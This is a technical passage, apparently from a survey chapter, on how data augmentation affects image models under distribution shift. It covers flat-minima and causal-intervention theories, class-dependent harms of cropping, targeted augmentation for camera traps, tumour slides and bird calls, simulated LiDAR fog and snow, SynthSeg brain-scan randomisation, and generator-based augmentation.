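Mintun and colleagues attributed many gains on simulated corruptions to the resemblance between training and test images. Measuring that resemblance requires the test corruption, so it cannot be done for changes nobody has seen yet. Two broader theories try to explain why augmentation might still help with such changes. One concerns how closely the augmented images surround the original, and the other concerns what makes domains differ. Neither theory rules out harm, and augmentation can raise error even when every label stays correct.

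### Flat minima

A minimum of the training loss is flat if small changes to the parameters hardly change the loss, and sharp if they raise it quickly. In *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, Yoo and Yoon argue that augmentation leads to flatter minima and that flatter minima protect against shift.

Their argument needs one condition. Around each training image x there must be a ball of some radius γ in which every altered image x + δ has a positive probability density:

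$$P_A(x+\delta\mid x)>0\quad\text{for all }\|\delta\|\le\gamma.$$

The argument then has three steps:

1. A small change to the input has the same effect on the output as some small change to the parameters. If a model multiplies its input 3 by a parameter 2, raising the input to 3.3 or the parameter to 2.2 gives 6.6 either way.
2. A network that fits all the augmented images perfectly has zero loss throughout the ball. By step 1, its loss also stays at zero for a range of nearby parameters, so the minimum is flat.
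3. Flatness lowers an upper limit on the error under shift.

With probability at least 1 − η, that limit is

$$E_T<\hat E_{\text{aug}}+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Div}(D,T)+\max_k\sqrt{\frac{v_k\ln(N/v_k)+\ln(M/\eta)}{N}}.$$

Here $E_T$ is the error on the shifted data, $\hat E_{\text{aug}}$ is the error on the augmented training data, and N is the number of augmented samples. M is the number of small regions needed to cover all possible parameters, and $v_k$ measures how complex the models in region k are. A larger γ allows larger regions, so M falls and the limit tightens.

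The middle term does not depend on the augmentation. Div(D, T) is twice the largest difference between an event's probability under the training data D and its probability under the shifted data T. Suppose a new hospital's scanner leaves a mark on every slide, and no training slide has one. The event "mark present" then has probability 0 in training and 1 in use, so the middle term equals 1. Since an error rate can't exceed 1, the bound gives no information about this shift, or about any other in which old and new images are that easy to tell apart.

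The theory also excludes Mixup and CutMix, which change labels. The proof treats the network as roughly linear and assumes it fits the augmented data perfectly. The condition is also stricter than it looks. An AugMix image depends on about a dozen random numbers, while a CIFAR image has 3,072 values, so AugMix images can't fill even a tiny ball around the original.

In their experiments, Yoo and Yoon therefore checked a weaker property, the share of augmented images within a given distance of the original. StyleAug, listed in the table, repaints images in random styles.

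| Training | CIFAR-100 images within distance 0.1 | CIFAR-100-C error | ImageNet images within distance 40 | ImageNet-C error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | – | 59.0 | – | 69.4 |
| AugMix | 2.0% | 42.6 | 1.1% | 69.3 |
| RandAugment | 0.6% | 46.6 | 0.3% | 66.9 |
| PixMix | 0.1% | 35.2 | 0.5% | 61.5 |
| DeepAugment | 0.0% | 62.3 | 1.1% | 56.7 |
| StyleAug | 0.0% | 70.9 | 0.0% | 75.5 |

DeepAugment provides the best support for the theory. It produced no nearby images on CIFAR-100 and raised the error there, but it produced many on ImageNet and lowered the error. The error on CIFAR-100 may also have risen because DeepAugment's distortions are too strong for such small images. The size of the gains, however, does not fit the theory. PixMix has few nearby images on CIFAR-100 but the largest gain, while AugMix has the most on ImageNet but gains almost nothing.

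Results on adversarial examples were weaker. Under one type of attack on CIFAR-100, AugMix lowered the error from 98.7% to 92.8% and PixMix to 90.7%. Under another type, every network misclassified more than 99% of the images.

The 2025 preprint of the same work also tested changes of domain on PACS, which has the same seven classes in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and on OfficeHome, another dataset with several domains. StyleAug did best on PACS, raising accuracy from 79.8% to 83.7%, although it produces no nearby images. Yoo and Yoon call their condition sufficient but not necessary, so this result does not refute it. PixMix is harder to reconcile with the condition, because it produces nearby images but lowered accuracy by 0.3 points on PACS and 4.5 on OfficeHome. The version published at the AAAI conference in 2026 leaves out both tests.

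The theory allows predictions because researchers can measure the distances before training. So far it separates some useful augmentations from useless ones on simulated corruptions, but it predicts poorly for new domains.

### Augmentation as a simulated intervention

StyleAug's success on PACS makes more sense if an edit's benefit depends on whether it changes the things that differ between domains. Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2020) develop this idea using causal analysis in *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*.

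Their example is a set of photographs of cows and camels, where the landscape is a shortcut like the background in the Waterbirds test. The country where someone took a photograph affects both the animal and the landscape, since Switzerland has many cows and much green pasture. Each image x depends on features $h_d$ that come from the domain, such as the colour of the ground, and on features $h_y$ that come from the label, such as the animal's shape:

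$$x=f(h_d,h_y).$$

One could break the link between animal and landscape by intervening in the world, for example by moving cows into a desert. An edit simulates this intervention if

$$\mathrm{aug}\big(f(h_d,h_y)\big)=f\big(\mathrm{do}(h_d),h_y\big).$$

In other words, editing the photograph must give the same kind of picture as changing the landscape first and then taking the photograph.

Suppose 45 of 50 cows stand on green ground and 45 of 50 camels stand on sand. A model that uses only the ground colour gets 90% right. Now suppose augmentation recolours the ground green or sandy at random. On average, 25 cows and 25 camels stand on each colour, so the ground predicts the animal no better than chance and the model has to learn shapes. In a country where every cow stands on sand and every camel on green ground, the first model would get every animal wrong, but a model that uses shape would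 not be affected.

Ilse and colleagues used this to choose edits. For each edit on a list, they train a classifier on images altered by that edit to recognise which domain each image came from. They keep the edit that makes the domain hardest to recognise, along with any others that make it about as hard. The procedure uses only the training domains. The table gives accuracy on new domains.

| Dataset | Chosen edits | Standard | Chosen edits only | All edits together |
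|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits at new angles | Rotation | 85.7% | 95.9% | 70.5% |
| Digits in misleading colours | Hue, shifting | 17.1% | 74.1% | 65.4% |
| PACS | Brightness, contrast, saturation, hue | 67.1% | 74.9% | 58.8% |

On the coloured digits, colour agreed with the label 80 to 90% of the time in training but only 10% in the test. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so a model that used only shape could reach at most 75% accuracy, and models trained with the chosen edits came close to this.

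Using all the edits was worse than standard training on two of the three datasets. An edit can do harm even when it preserves the label. Random rotation, for example, was especially harmful on PACS. A sideways horse is still a horse, but animals and people are usually upright, so rotation removes a useful clue.

Ilse and colleagues used this account to choose augmentations before seeing the test domain, which is stronger evidence than explaining the results afterwards. But they built the two digit datasets around a rotation and a colour change, and both were among the augmentations available to choose from. PACS is the only one of the three datasets with a shift they did not construct, and the network they used there, AlexNet, was already old.

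The selection rule can also favor a useless edit, since turning every image black would hide the domain perfectly. The rule therefore works only if someone has first drawn up a list of sensible edits. Usually, no one can check that the edits cover everything that differs between domains, but partial coverage can still help. In a simulation with five domain features and five label features, adding noise to at least three of the domain features lowered error on new data, even when some label features got noise too.

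### How correct extra data can raise error

Extra examples with correct labels can also make a model worse. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows this with linear regression on three inputs. The following numbers fit that example.

Suppose the true rule is y = 4x₁ + 4x₃, and the only training example is (0, 0, 1), with the label 4. Many rules fit this example, and the method picks the one whose squared coefficients have the smallest sum, which is y = 4x₃. Augmentation then adds an altered copy, (1, 1, 0), which preserves the correct label of 4. The coefficients of x₁ and x₂ must now add up to 4, and splitting that total evenly gives the smallest sum of squares, so the method picks y = 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 4x₃.

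Suppose that in new data x₁² averages 1, x₂² averages 10, and x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated with mean zero.

| Training data | Learned rule | True value minus prediction | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 4x₃ | 4x₁ | 16 × 1 = 16 |
| Original and altered copy | 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 4x₃ | 2x₁ − 2x₂ | 4 × 1 + 4 × 10 = 44 |

The copy improved the coefficient of x₁ but gave x₂ a weight it should not have, and x₂ varies much more. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the true coefficients, with a positive sum, and λ₁ and λ₂ are the averages of x₁² and x₂², the copy does harm exactly when

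$$\lambda_2(\theta_1-3\theta_2)>\lambda_1(3\theta_1-\theta_2).$$

In this case, the inequality is 40 > 12. If both inputs varied equally, the copy would lower the error from 16 to 8. Adding another example, (0, 1, 0) with the label 0, would determine the whole rule and remove the error.

The condition depends on the true coefficients, which are unknown in real problems, so practitioners can't use it to decide which edits to avoid. But it suggests that the harm should shrink as the training set grows. Raghunathan and colleagues found this pattern on CIFAR-10 with adversarial training, which adds images altered to fool the network.

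Their remedy is robust self-training. An ordinary model first labels a large set of unlabelled images, and a new model then trains on these images, the original images and altered versions of both. For linear regression without noise, they prove that this never does worse on unaltered data than ordinary training. With neural networks, it recovered only part of the loss. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 95.2% with standard training, 87.3% with adversarial training and 91.8% with the remedy, which also used 500,000 extra images. Random rotations and shifts raised clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.1% even without the remedy. The linear example therefore proves that augmentation can do harm, but not that everyday edits commonly do.

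### Classes that lose accuracy while the average rises

Augmentation can also reduce accuracy on some classes while raising the average. In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet with random crops of varying strength. Stronger cropping raised average accuracy, but accuracy on "barn spider" fell from 68% to 46%, and on "academic gown" from 62% to 40%. The harm carried over to a new task when they froze the networks and trained only a new final layer to recognise species in iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. On one species, accuracy was 70% when the original training used no cropping and 30% when it did.

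Estimates of how many classes suffer depend on the test. Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021), in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, compared pairs of networks and found that cropping hurt an average of 12.3% of classes per pair. Only 17 of the 1,000 classes lost accuracy in more than 70% of the pairs, so much of the 12.3% may be due to chance. Balestriero and colleagues found statistical evidence that cropping failed to help 4.5% of classes with a ResNet-50, but only 1.0% with a vision transformer and 0.1% with the newer ConvNeXt-tiny.

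They attribute the losses to edits that preserve the label for some classes but not others. Trained networks could recognise some classes from 8% of the picture, while other classes became harder to recognise once about half of it was gone. Such edits can't be the whole cause, because weight decay, which penalises large parameters and does not change the images, also helped some classes and hurt others.

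Kirichenko and colleagues, who traced much of the loss to ambiguous labels, found that this applies to the barn spider. When they accepted any correct label for an image, the strongest cropping gave the best accuracy on that class. Under the original labels, 83 classes lost more than four points, over twice as many as under the looser scoring. They also sorted the confusions that grew with cropping:

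- 53% were between similar things, such as a violin and a cello.
- 21% were between things that appear together, such as an academic gown and a mortarboard.
- 16% were between classes that mean nearly the same, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses".
- 10% were between unrelated things, such as a bath towel and a pillow.

### Which classes need milder edits?

Balestriero and colleagues tried turning off cropping for the classes it harmed, but accuracy on those classes still fell. They suggested that cropping the other classes biases the whole network.

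Kirichenko and colleagues offer a more specific explanation. If crops of cars teach the network to call a wheel a "car", then the car images, rather than the wheel images, need milder cropping. They therefore looked for the classes that the network wrongly predicted more often as cropping grew stronger. For each of these, they chose the cropping strength that gave the fewest errors, counting both images wrongly assigned to the class and images of the class that the network missed.

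| Cropping | All classes | 50 worst-affected classes |
|---|---|---|
| Strong for every class | 76.8% | 53.9% |
| Mild for every class | 74.7% | 59.1% |
| None for the classes that suffer | 76.1% | 43.0% |
| Adjusted for the 50 classes most often wrongly predicted | 76.7% | 56.3% |

Leaving the affected classes uncropped lowered their accuracy by almost 11 points. The adjusted policy gave them nearly half the improvement that mild cropping would have, and average accuracy barely fell. The remedy suggested by the explanation therefore worked, although Kirichenko and colleagues appear to have chosen the classes and measured the gain on the same validation images, which may overstate the gain. Adjusting the policy for just ten classes also raised a vision transformer's accuracy on its affected classes from 52.3% to 55.5%.

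*Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) treats these effects as a two-player game and reports that, on five datasets, this approach reduced how much augmentation widened the range of accuracies across classes. A narrower range does not by itself show that the weakest classes gained, because it can also come from lower accuracy on the best classes.

These losses matter more when the mix of classes changes between training and use. In the table, strong cropping lowers accuracy on the 50 affected classes by 5.2 points compared with mild cropping, and raises it on the other 950 by 2.5 points. The affected classes make up 5% of ImageNet's test images. If accuracy on each class stayed the same, mild cropping would give the better average once the affected classes made up more than about a third of the images.

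## What is gained by designing an augmentation for a known shift?

Ilse and colleagues chose edits that make an image's domain hard to recognise. This works if all the differences between domains are useless for prediction, but some may be useful. The background of a wildlife photograph, for example, shows whether the camera is in a savanna or a rainforest, which helps to identify a blurred animal. In *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (2023), Gao, Sagawa and colleagues therefore argue for randomising only the useless differences. This requires knowledge of the shift, but it improved performance on new cameras, hospitals and microphones much more than generic augmentation did.

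### Which features to randomise

Gao and colleagues sort input features by whether they vary between domains and whether they predict the label across all domains. The table gives an example of each kind for camera traps, which automatically photograph passing animals.

| | Similar in all domains | Varies between domains |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts the label | The animal's appearance | Habitat |
| Does not predict the label | The direction the animal faces | The exact trees and rocks in view |

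The trees and rocks are spurious features. If the only training camera that photographed leopards points at two trees, a network may treat two trees as a sign of a leopard.

An input can be written as x = f(o, n, r, s), where o is the object, n is irrelevant variation, r stands for the useful domain features and s for the spurious ones. A prime marks a random replacement. The three kinds of augmentation then produce

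$$\begin{aligned}\text{generic:}\quad & f(o,n',r,s)\\ \text{domain-invariant:}\quad & f(o,n,r',s')\\ \text{targeted:}\quad & f(o,n,r,s').\end{aligned}$$

Mirroring the leopard photograph is a generic augmentation, and it leaves both trees in view. Pasting the leopard onto any background is a domain-invariant augmentation, and it removes the habitat along with the trees. A targeted augmentation pastes the leopard only onto backgrounds from similar habitats, which removes the trees but keeps the type of habitat.

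### Why more examples from the same domains do not help

Gao and colleagues analyse the problem with linear regression. Each domain has fixed attributes $\mu_r$ (useful) and $\mu_s$ (spurious), whose entries come independently from a normal distribution with variance τ². Each example shows these attributes with added noise of variance σ². The number to predict is

$$y=\beta_o\cdot o+\beta_r\cdot\mu_r+\varepsilon,$$

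where ε is random error, so the spurious attributes have no effect on it.

Suppose a model trains on two cameras. Habitat is 1 for forest and −1 for savanna, and brightness and tint are spurious.

| Camera | Habitat | Brightness | Tint | Effect on y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training camera A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Training camera B | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| New camera | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The correct rule gives habitat a weight of 1 and brightness and tint a weight of 0. But a weight of 2/3 on habitat and 1/3 each on brightness and tint also fits both training cameras exactly. If the noise is small, least squares gives weights close to these, because spreading the weight averages out the noise in the individual features. On the new camera, these weights predict 2/3 − 1/3 − 1/3 = 0 instead of 1. More photographs from cameras A and B would not correct the weights, since each camera always shows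 the same combination of attributes. Randomising brightness and tint would help, because only habitat would then predict y.

The same thing happens whenever the number of training domains D is smaller than the number of domain attributes p. The training domains don't cover p − D of the directions, and on average these directions account for a fraction 1 − D/p of the squared useful weights. The theorems assume unlimited examples from each domain and give the excess error, which is the expected squared error on new domains minus that of the best linear model.

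| Augmentation | Excess error |
|---|---|
| None or generic | At least K(1 − D/p), if D < p |
| Domain-invariant | Exactly K, for any D |
| Targeted | At most K·B |

Here K is the cost of ignoring every domain attribute, and B depends only on the number of useful attributes, $p_r$:

$$K=\frac{\tau^2\gamma^2\|\beta_r\|^2}{1+\gamma^2},\qquad B=\frac1D+\frac{2(p_r+2)\ln(4Dp_r)}{D(1+c\gamma^2)^2},\qquad \gamma^2=\frac{\tau^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

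The bound for targeted augmentation requires γ² > 1, which means that domains differ more from each other than examples within a domain do. The constant c can be any number between 0 and 1 for which D exceeds $2(p_r+2)\ln(4Dp_r)/(1-c)^2$.

With 5 useful attributes, 500 spurious ones, γ² = 10 and 250 training domains, the excess error is at least 0.50K without augmentation, K with domain-invariant augmentation, and at most 0.034K with targeted augmentation (for c = 0.3).

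Another theorem gives conditions under which targeted augmentation must outperform no augmentation. With these attributes and this γ², the conditions hold only for 240 to 311 training domains, but in simulations the advantage was also large outside that range. Generic augmentation didn't help in simulations with 100,000 examples. With only 5,000 examples, it lowered error because it kept the model from memorising examples by their irrelevant features, but targeted augmentation was still clearly better with fewer than 1,000 domains.

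The theory assumes that new domains come from the same distribution as the training domains. It also assumes that a designer can randomise the spurious features without changing the useful ones, which is harder in a real photograph than in a list of numbers.

### Camera traps, tumour slides and bird calls

Gao and colleagues designed one augmentation for each of three datasets.

The camera-trap task is to name the species in a photograph, and the training photographs come from 243 cameras. The augmentation cuts out the animal with a ready-made mask and pastes it onto an animal-free photograph from a training camera that has also recorded that species. This changes the trees and rocks but roughly preserves the habitat.

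Hospitals stain the tissue on tumour slides slightly differently, so colour is spurious. The appearance of the cells also varies between hospitals, because they see different stages of cancer, but it is useful. Stain colour jitter, an older method, changes only the colour. It takes the negative logarithm of each pixel's brightness, converts the result into an amount S of each stain, replaces S with αS + β for random α near 1 and β near 0, and converts back. With a single stain, α = 1.2 and β = 0, a dark spot that lets through 50% of the light would let through 44% after the change, and a pale spot would go only from 90% to 88%, much as if the stain were stronger.

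The bird-call training clips come from nine microphones in Hawaii, the Amazon basin and the north-eastern United States. Each clip is turned into a spectrogram, a picture of the strength of each pitch over time. The augmentation cuts out the bird's call and pastes it onto a birdless recording from the same region, to keep useful background sounds such as local insects. It then varies the spectrogram's colours to imitate different microphone settings.

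The table gives results on new domains. Macro F1 combines missed examples and false alarms for each class, then averages over classes, so rare species count as much as common ones. LISA mixes images selectively across domains or labels.

| Test data | Unaugmented | Best generic | LISA | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera traps, macro F1 | 30.2 | 33.3 (RandAugment) | 29.6 | 36.5 |
| Tumour slides, accuracy | 65.2% | 75.3% (RandAugment) | 73.6% | 90.5% |
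| Bird calls, macro F1 | 27.8 | 31.8 (random pitch filters) | 29.4 | 37.8 |

Some generic methods made results worse. CutMix lowered the score to 28.4 on camera traps and to 60.9% on tumour slides. SpecAugment, which blanks out stretches of time and bands of pitch, lowered the bird-call score to 22.8, although it raised the score on familiar microphones from 70.0 to 71.4. Gao and colleagues suggest that such methods can also distort useful features.

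Better performance on familiar domains does not explain the gains from targeted augmentation on new domains. Noise reduction and targeted augmentation scored almost the same on familiar microphones (75.4 and 75.6), but on new microphones noise reduction scored 31.6 and targeted augmentation scored 37.8. On camera traps, targeted augmentation also provided effective robustness, meaning that it improved the new-camera score more than the familiar-camera score predicted, while generic augmentation improved it only as much as predicted.

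Much of the loss on new microphones remains. A network trained on a few hundred clips from the new microphones scored 51.9 on other clips from those microphones. The bird-call test is also small, with 724 clips from three microphones.

The networks in the table are old, and the gains were smaller with CLIP, a larger model pretrained on images and captions from the web. Targeted augmentation raised CLIP's accuracy on tumour slides from 96.0% to 97.1% and its camera-trap score from 43.5 to 45.5.

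### Replacing expert knowledge with unlabelled images

Unlabelled images from the new domain can replace some of the designer's knowledge. *Connect Later* (Qu and Xie, 2024) used them for contrastive pretraining, which teaches a network to give similar features to two altered copies of one image and different features to different images. This raised accuracy on tumour slides from 65.2% to 91.4%, slightly higher than stain jitter achieved without such images. On camera-trap images, the score rose only from 30.4 to 31.2.

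Their explanation concerns how easily a classifier confuses the altered images. In theory, pretraining carries over to a new domain if images that share a class or a domain are easier to confuse than images that share neither. The tumour slides met this condition. The camera-trap images narrowly missed it, because the confusion rate between different species was 7.1% at the same camera and 7.6% at different cameras.

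Qu and Xie therefore added targeted augmentation after pretraining, and the combination beat either method alone on all four of their tasks. Two of the tasks come from astronomy, where labels exist mainly for bright, nearby objects. For these, the augmentation simulates how each object would look from farther away.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces*, tried to avoid designing a separate augmentation for each dataset. Their program mixes the amplitudes of a labelled training image and an unlabelled image from the new domain, but keeps the labelled image's phases. It also blends the two images pixel by pixel to restore detail, then averages the two results. The table shows macro F1 for camera traps and birds, and accuracy for the others. The galaxy images come from a new telescope.

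| Training | Camera traps | Tumour slides | Bird calls | Galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the augmentation | 31.2 | 91.4% | 30.1 | 49.5% |
| Pixel blending only | 29.1 | 69.8% | 32.4 | 50.5% |
| Amplitude mixing only | 34.2 | 95.3% | 35.1 | 58.5% |
| Both | 36.3 | 96.3% | 38.3 | 62.3% |

On camera traps and bird calls, the full method did about as well as the expert designs of Gao and colleagues, which scored 36.5 and 37.8. Part of its lead over stain jitter on tumour slides (96.3% against 90.5%) may come from pretraining, which had already brought the network to 91.4%. The method also needs images from the new domain and careful tuning. Wang and colleagues found that performance on new domains varied clearly with the two blending ratios.

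A follow-up, *D-GAP* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), removed one manual choice by using the network's gradients to set the strength of the amplitude mixing. The more sensitive the loss is to a wave's amplitude, the more of that amplitude comes from the new domain. Reported gains over generic methods range from 2.1 points on camera traps to 9.3 on galaxies. The earlier version reported gains of 3.0 and 9.1, but it was compared with fewer methods, so it is unclear how much the gradients add.

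### Simulated fog and snow for laser scanners

When physics describes the shift, a designer can simulate it directly. Many self-driving cars carry a laser scanner (LiDAR), which sends out light pulses and calculates distances from the time each echo takes to return. Fog weakens the echo from a solid object and produces false echoes of its own. Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2021), in *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection*, added both effects to scans from clear weather. If $P_{\text{clear}}$ is the strength of an echo in clear air, R the distance to the object and α the density of the fog, the object's echo becomes

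$$P_{\text{fog}}=e^{-2\alpha R}\,P_{\text{clear}}.$$

When visibility is about 50 metres, α is 0.06, and an object 30 metres away returns 2.7% of its usual echo. The program also calculates the strongest echo from the fog. If that echo is stronger than the object's, the program moves the measured point to a false position in mid-air.

The team trained five detectors on 3,469 scans with varying amounts of simulated fog, then tested them on 786 real scans taken in dense fog. The table gives average precision for cars of moderate difficulty. This score rises when a detector finds more cars and falls when it raises more false alarms.

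| Detector | Real dense fog: clear training | with simulated fog | Clear weather: clear training | with simulated fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PV-RCNN | 46.0 | 47.4 | 77.1 | 76.8 |
| PointRCNN | 45.0 | 48.0 | 76.5 | 76.6 |
| SECOND | 43.0 | 44.0 | 75.2 | 76.0 |
| Part-A² | 38.2 | 42.8 | 73.8 | 73.9 |
| PointPillars | 35.2 | 39.1 | 74.6 | 74.6 |

All five detectors improved in real fog and lost little or nothing in clear weather. However, the gains of 1.0 to 4.6 points are small compared with the 31 to 39 point gap between dense fog and clear weather. Training can't help a detector find an object whose echo never reaches the sensor. On pedestrians, three detectors improved and two got worse.

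Snow needs a different simulation because its particles are larger. In *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection*, Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2022) place individual simulated flakes at random around the scanner and calculate how much of each beam the flakes block or reflect. They also weaken echoes from the road, since wet ground reflects much of the light away from the sensor. Training with both effects improved all seven detectors in real heavy snow by 0.5 to 2.1 points. PV-RCNN gained the most, rising from 39.7 to 41.8.

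These detectors date from 2022 or earlier, but the tests are useful because they measure simulated weather against the real thing.

### Randomising the contrast of brain scans

A designer who knows what will vary, but not how, can randomise it widely instead of imitating a particular new domain. Billot, Greve and colleagues (2021), in *SynthSeg*, did this for software that divides brain scans into anatomical regions. The same tissue can look bright in one type of scan and dark in another, and scanners also differ in resolution. The program makes each training scan as follows:

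1. It takes a three-dimensional map of a brain's regions and warps it at random.
2. It draws a random brightness and graininess for each region and fills the region accordingly.
3. It adds uneven brightness across the scan, then blurs and coarsens the result to imitate a random slice thickness.

The network learns to recover the warped map without training on any real scans. Most of its training images don't look like the output of any real scanner.

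A network trained on real T1 scans, a standard type of MRI, had a Dice score of 0.91 on scans from a collection used in its training, compared with 0.88 for SynthSeg. Dice scores measure the overlap between predicted and reference regions, and 1 is a perfect match. On four other T1 collections, SynthSeg scored 0.84 to 0.88 and the other network 0.82 to 0.86. Randomising contrast therefore reduced accuracy somewhat on familiar scans, where brightness is a reliable clue, but improved it on the others.

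SynthSeg also worked on types of scan that a network trained only on T1 could not handle. It scored 0.78 on FLAIR, another type of MRI, and 0.76 on CT, which uses X-rays. The best competing methods scored 0.73 and 0.71, although some competing methods adapted to each new type of scan. The CT test had only six scans, and many of the reference regions came from other software instead of a human expert.

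### When the designer misjudges the shift

A designer may randomise too much and destroy useful features. Gao and colleagues tested this by pasting animals onto backgrounds from all cameras and bird calls onto recordings from all regions. The camera-trap score fell from 36.5 to 34.7 and the bird-call score from 37.8 to 33.7. Both were still above the best generic method, so losing habitat information did much less harm than breaking the spurious links did good. Domain-invariant augmentation looks worse in the theory than in these tests, but it also beat no augmentation in simulations with few examples and few domains.

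Randomising too little leaves the spurious link in place. Varying only the colours of the bird-call spectrograms gave a score of 26.1, below the 27.8 without augmentation. The camera-trap rule has a similar problem when only one training camera has recorded a species. The program can then paste that animal only onto backgrounds from that camera, so the background still predicts the species.

An augmentation that closely imitates the new domain can also be too narrow. When Billot and colleagues retrained SynthSeg to imitate each target's resolution, its average Dice score fell by 0.014, and imitating contrast as well lowered it by 0.026. Slightly narrower ranges of brightness and graininess made almost no difference, but much narrower ones lowered the score by 0.021. Billot and colleagues suggest that wide randomisation compensates for errors in the simulation, which fills each region with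 simple random grain.

Simulating the wrong physics can make a model worse than no augmentation. Training PV-RCNN on simulated fog lowered its score in real heavy snow from 39.7 to 38.2, and in clear weather from 45.4 to 43.4. Hahner and colleagues tested seven detectors in heavy snow, and training on simulated fog made four of them worse. A cruder snow simulation, which weakens all echoes according to distance, also lowered PV-RCNN's score slightly, to 39.2. The details of a fog simulation can matter too. *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (2024) reports that a more exact model of droplet sizes changed measured accuracy on cars by about 10% in one kind of dense fog, though a simpler approximation gave comparable results in moderate fog.

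Some inputs from the new domain may be impossible to produce by editing the training data, however well the designer understands the shift. Qu and Xie construct an example in which targeted augmentation alone fails for this reason, but adding pretraining on unlabelled data from the new domain eliminates the error.

A designer can catch some of these mistakes by testing on a domain kept out of training. For the camera traps, Gao and colleagues chose their settings using images from cameras that appeared in neither the training set nor the final test set.

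## Can generative models supply conditions that the training data lack?

A generative model trained on a large collection of images may be able to show conditions that no edit of the training data can produce. For example, someone who has no photographs of zebras at night can ask the model for them without writing a simulation of darkness. Adding generated images to the training data has raised accuracy considerably in some tests on real shifted images. But real photographs have usually been more useful when people could find suitable ones.

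Most methods follow four steps, and each can go wrong:

1. Name the missing condition, such as "at night". The condition that matters may not occur to anyone.
2. Generate new images of that condition, or edit real ones to show it. The generator may draw the object incorrectly.
3. Filter out the failures. The filter may also throw away good but unusual images.
4. Mix the rest with the real training images. Poor generated images can lower accuracy.

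DeepAugment, which distorts images with a damaged network, avoids most of these steps but can't aim at a particular condition.

### Learning a change of conditions from unlabelled images

An early approach learned the condition from example images instead of a description. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, trained a generator on two sets of unlabelled images, such as traffic signs with and without snow, to turn one kind into the other while keeping the content. Its output is G(x, δ), where x is the original image and δ is a short list of numbers that controls how the condition looks. Two numbers were enough for small images of digits, but traffic signs needed eight.

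The classifier f then trains on the versions it finds hardest:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L\big(f_\theta(G(x,\delta)),y\big)\Big].$$

Finding the exact maximum is impractical, so Robey and colleagues tried three substitutes. "Random variation" draws δ at random. "Worst of several" draws several values of δ at random and keeps the one with the highest loss. "Adversarial variation" changes δ in small steps that raise the loss.

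In some tests, they used a natural shift by sorting real photographs of house numbers and traffic signs by brightness or contrast, then training on labelled images from the low end and testing on the high end. The table shows accuracy.

| Test | Standard | Random variation | Worst of several | Adversarial variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, brightness | 30.5% | 69.5% | 70.9% | 52.2% |
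| House numbers, contrast | 55.9% | 74.1% | 74.3% | 55.2% |
| Traffic signs, brightness | 40.3% | 48.3% | 50.4% | 64.8% |
| Traffic signs, contrast | 44.5% | 69.4% | 68.4% | 55.1% |

The gains are large, but the generator had been trained on unlabelled images from the high end, so the condition was not new to it. The comparison also omits a simple alternative, brightening the training images with ordinary software.

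A generator trained on one dataset can be reused on another. In one case, a generator that had learned a brightness change from one collection of traffic signs raised accuracy on a second collection from 47.6% to 73.0%. A generator can also help with stronger versions of the condition it learned. In a test with simulated haze, accuracy in the heaviest haze was 70.1% with a generator trained only on mild haze, compared with 47.5% for a standard network trained on labelled images of mild haze.

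The benefit depends on the quality of the generator. Robey and colleagues saved copies of one generator at different points in its training and used each to train classifiers. The earliest copy produced random noise and gave almost no benefit, and later copies gave steadily more.

The comparison with AugMix on ImageNet-C is less convincing. AugMix scored 1.1% on snow in a 50-class task, where random guessing would score 2%, so something probably went wrong in training that network.

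### Traffic signs in snow and rain

Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *From Snow to Rain*, tested these methods again on small pictures of traffic signs. The test images had simulated snow and rain at five levels of severity. Each network trained on 19,610 clear images and an altered copy of each, except the standard network, which trained only on clear images.

In the heaviest snow, the three learned methods scored about 76%, while standard training scored below 70% and AugMix about 55%. The table shows accuracy in the heaviest rain, which depended heavily on the strength of the generated rain.

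| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard | 57.9% |
| AugMix | 29.7% |
| Random variation, heavy rain | 59.2% |
| Random variation, mild rain | 66.1% |
| Adversarial variation, heavy rain | 62.8% |
| Adversarial variation, mild rain | 70.2% |

Random variation with heavy rain barely beat standard training, and milder rain worked better even though the test used the heaviest rain. One possible reason is that heavy generated rain hides so much of the sign that the label is no longer recognisable. For snow, the stronger setting worked better, by two to three points for some methods.

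Adversarial variation with heavy rain also improved calibration. It reduced the expected calibration error, the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy, to 20.6% in the heaviest rain, compared with more than 30% for standard training and 54.6% for AugMix.

Random variation needs the least computation of the three methods because it runs the generator only once per training image. Of the other two, one used ten random draws and the other used ten gradient steps. None of the methods slows the finished classifier. Adversarial variation gave significantly higher accuracy than random variation in the heaviest rain but not in the heaviest snow, and calibration did not differ significantly in either.

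The classifier had only four layers, two of them convolutional, so it is unclear whether the results hold for modern networks. AugMix also ran without its consistency loss. An earlier study by several of the same researchers found AugMix competitive or better on accuracy when only brightness or contrast changed. A learned generator may therefore be worth the effort mainly for changes such as snow, which simple edits imitate poorly.

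### Editing real photographs by description

Newer methods use text-guided diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step to produce a picture that matches a written description. To edit a photograph, the program adds noise to it, using more noise to allow larger changes, and then removes the noise under a new description.

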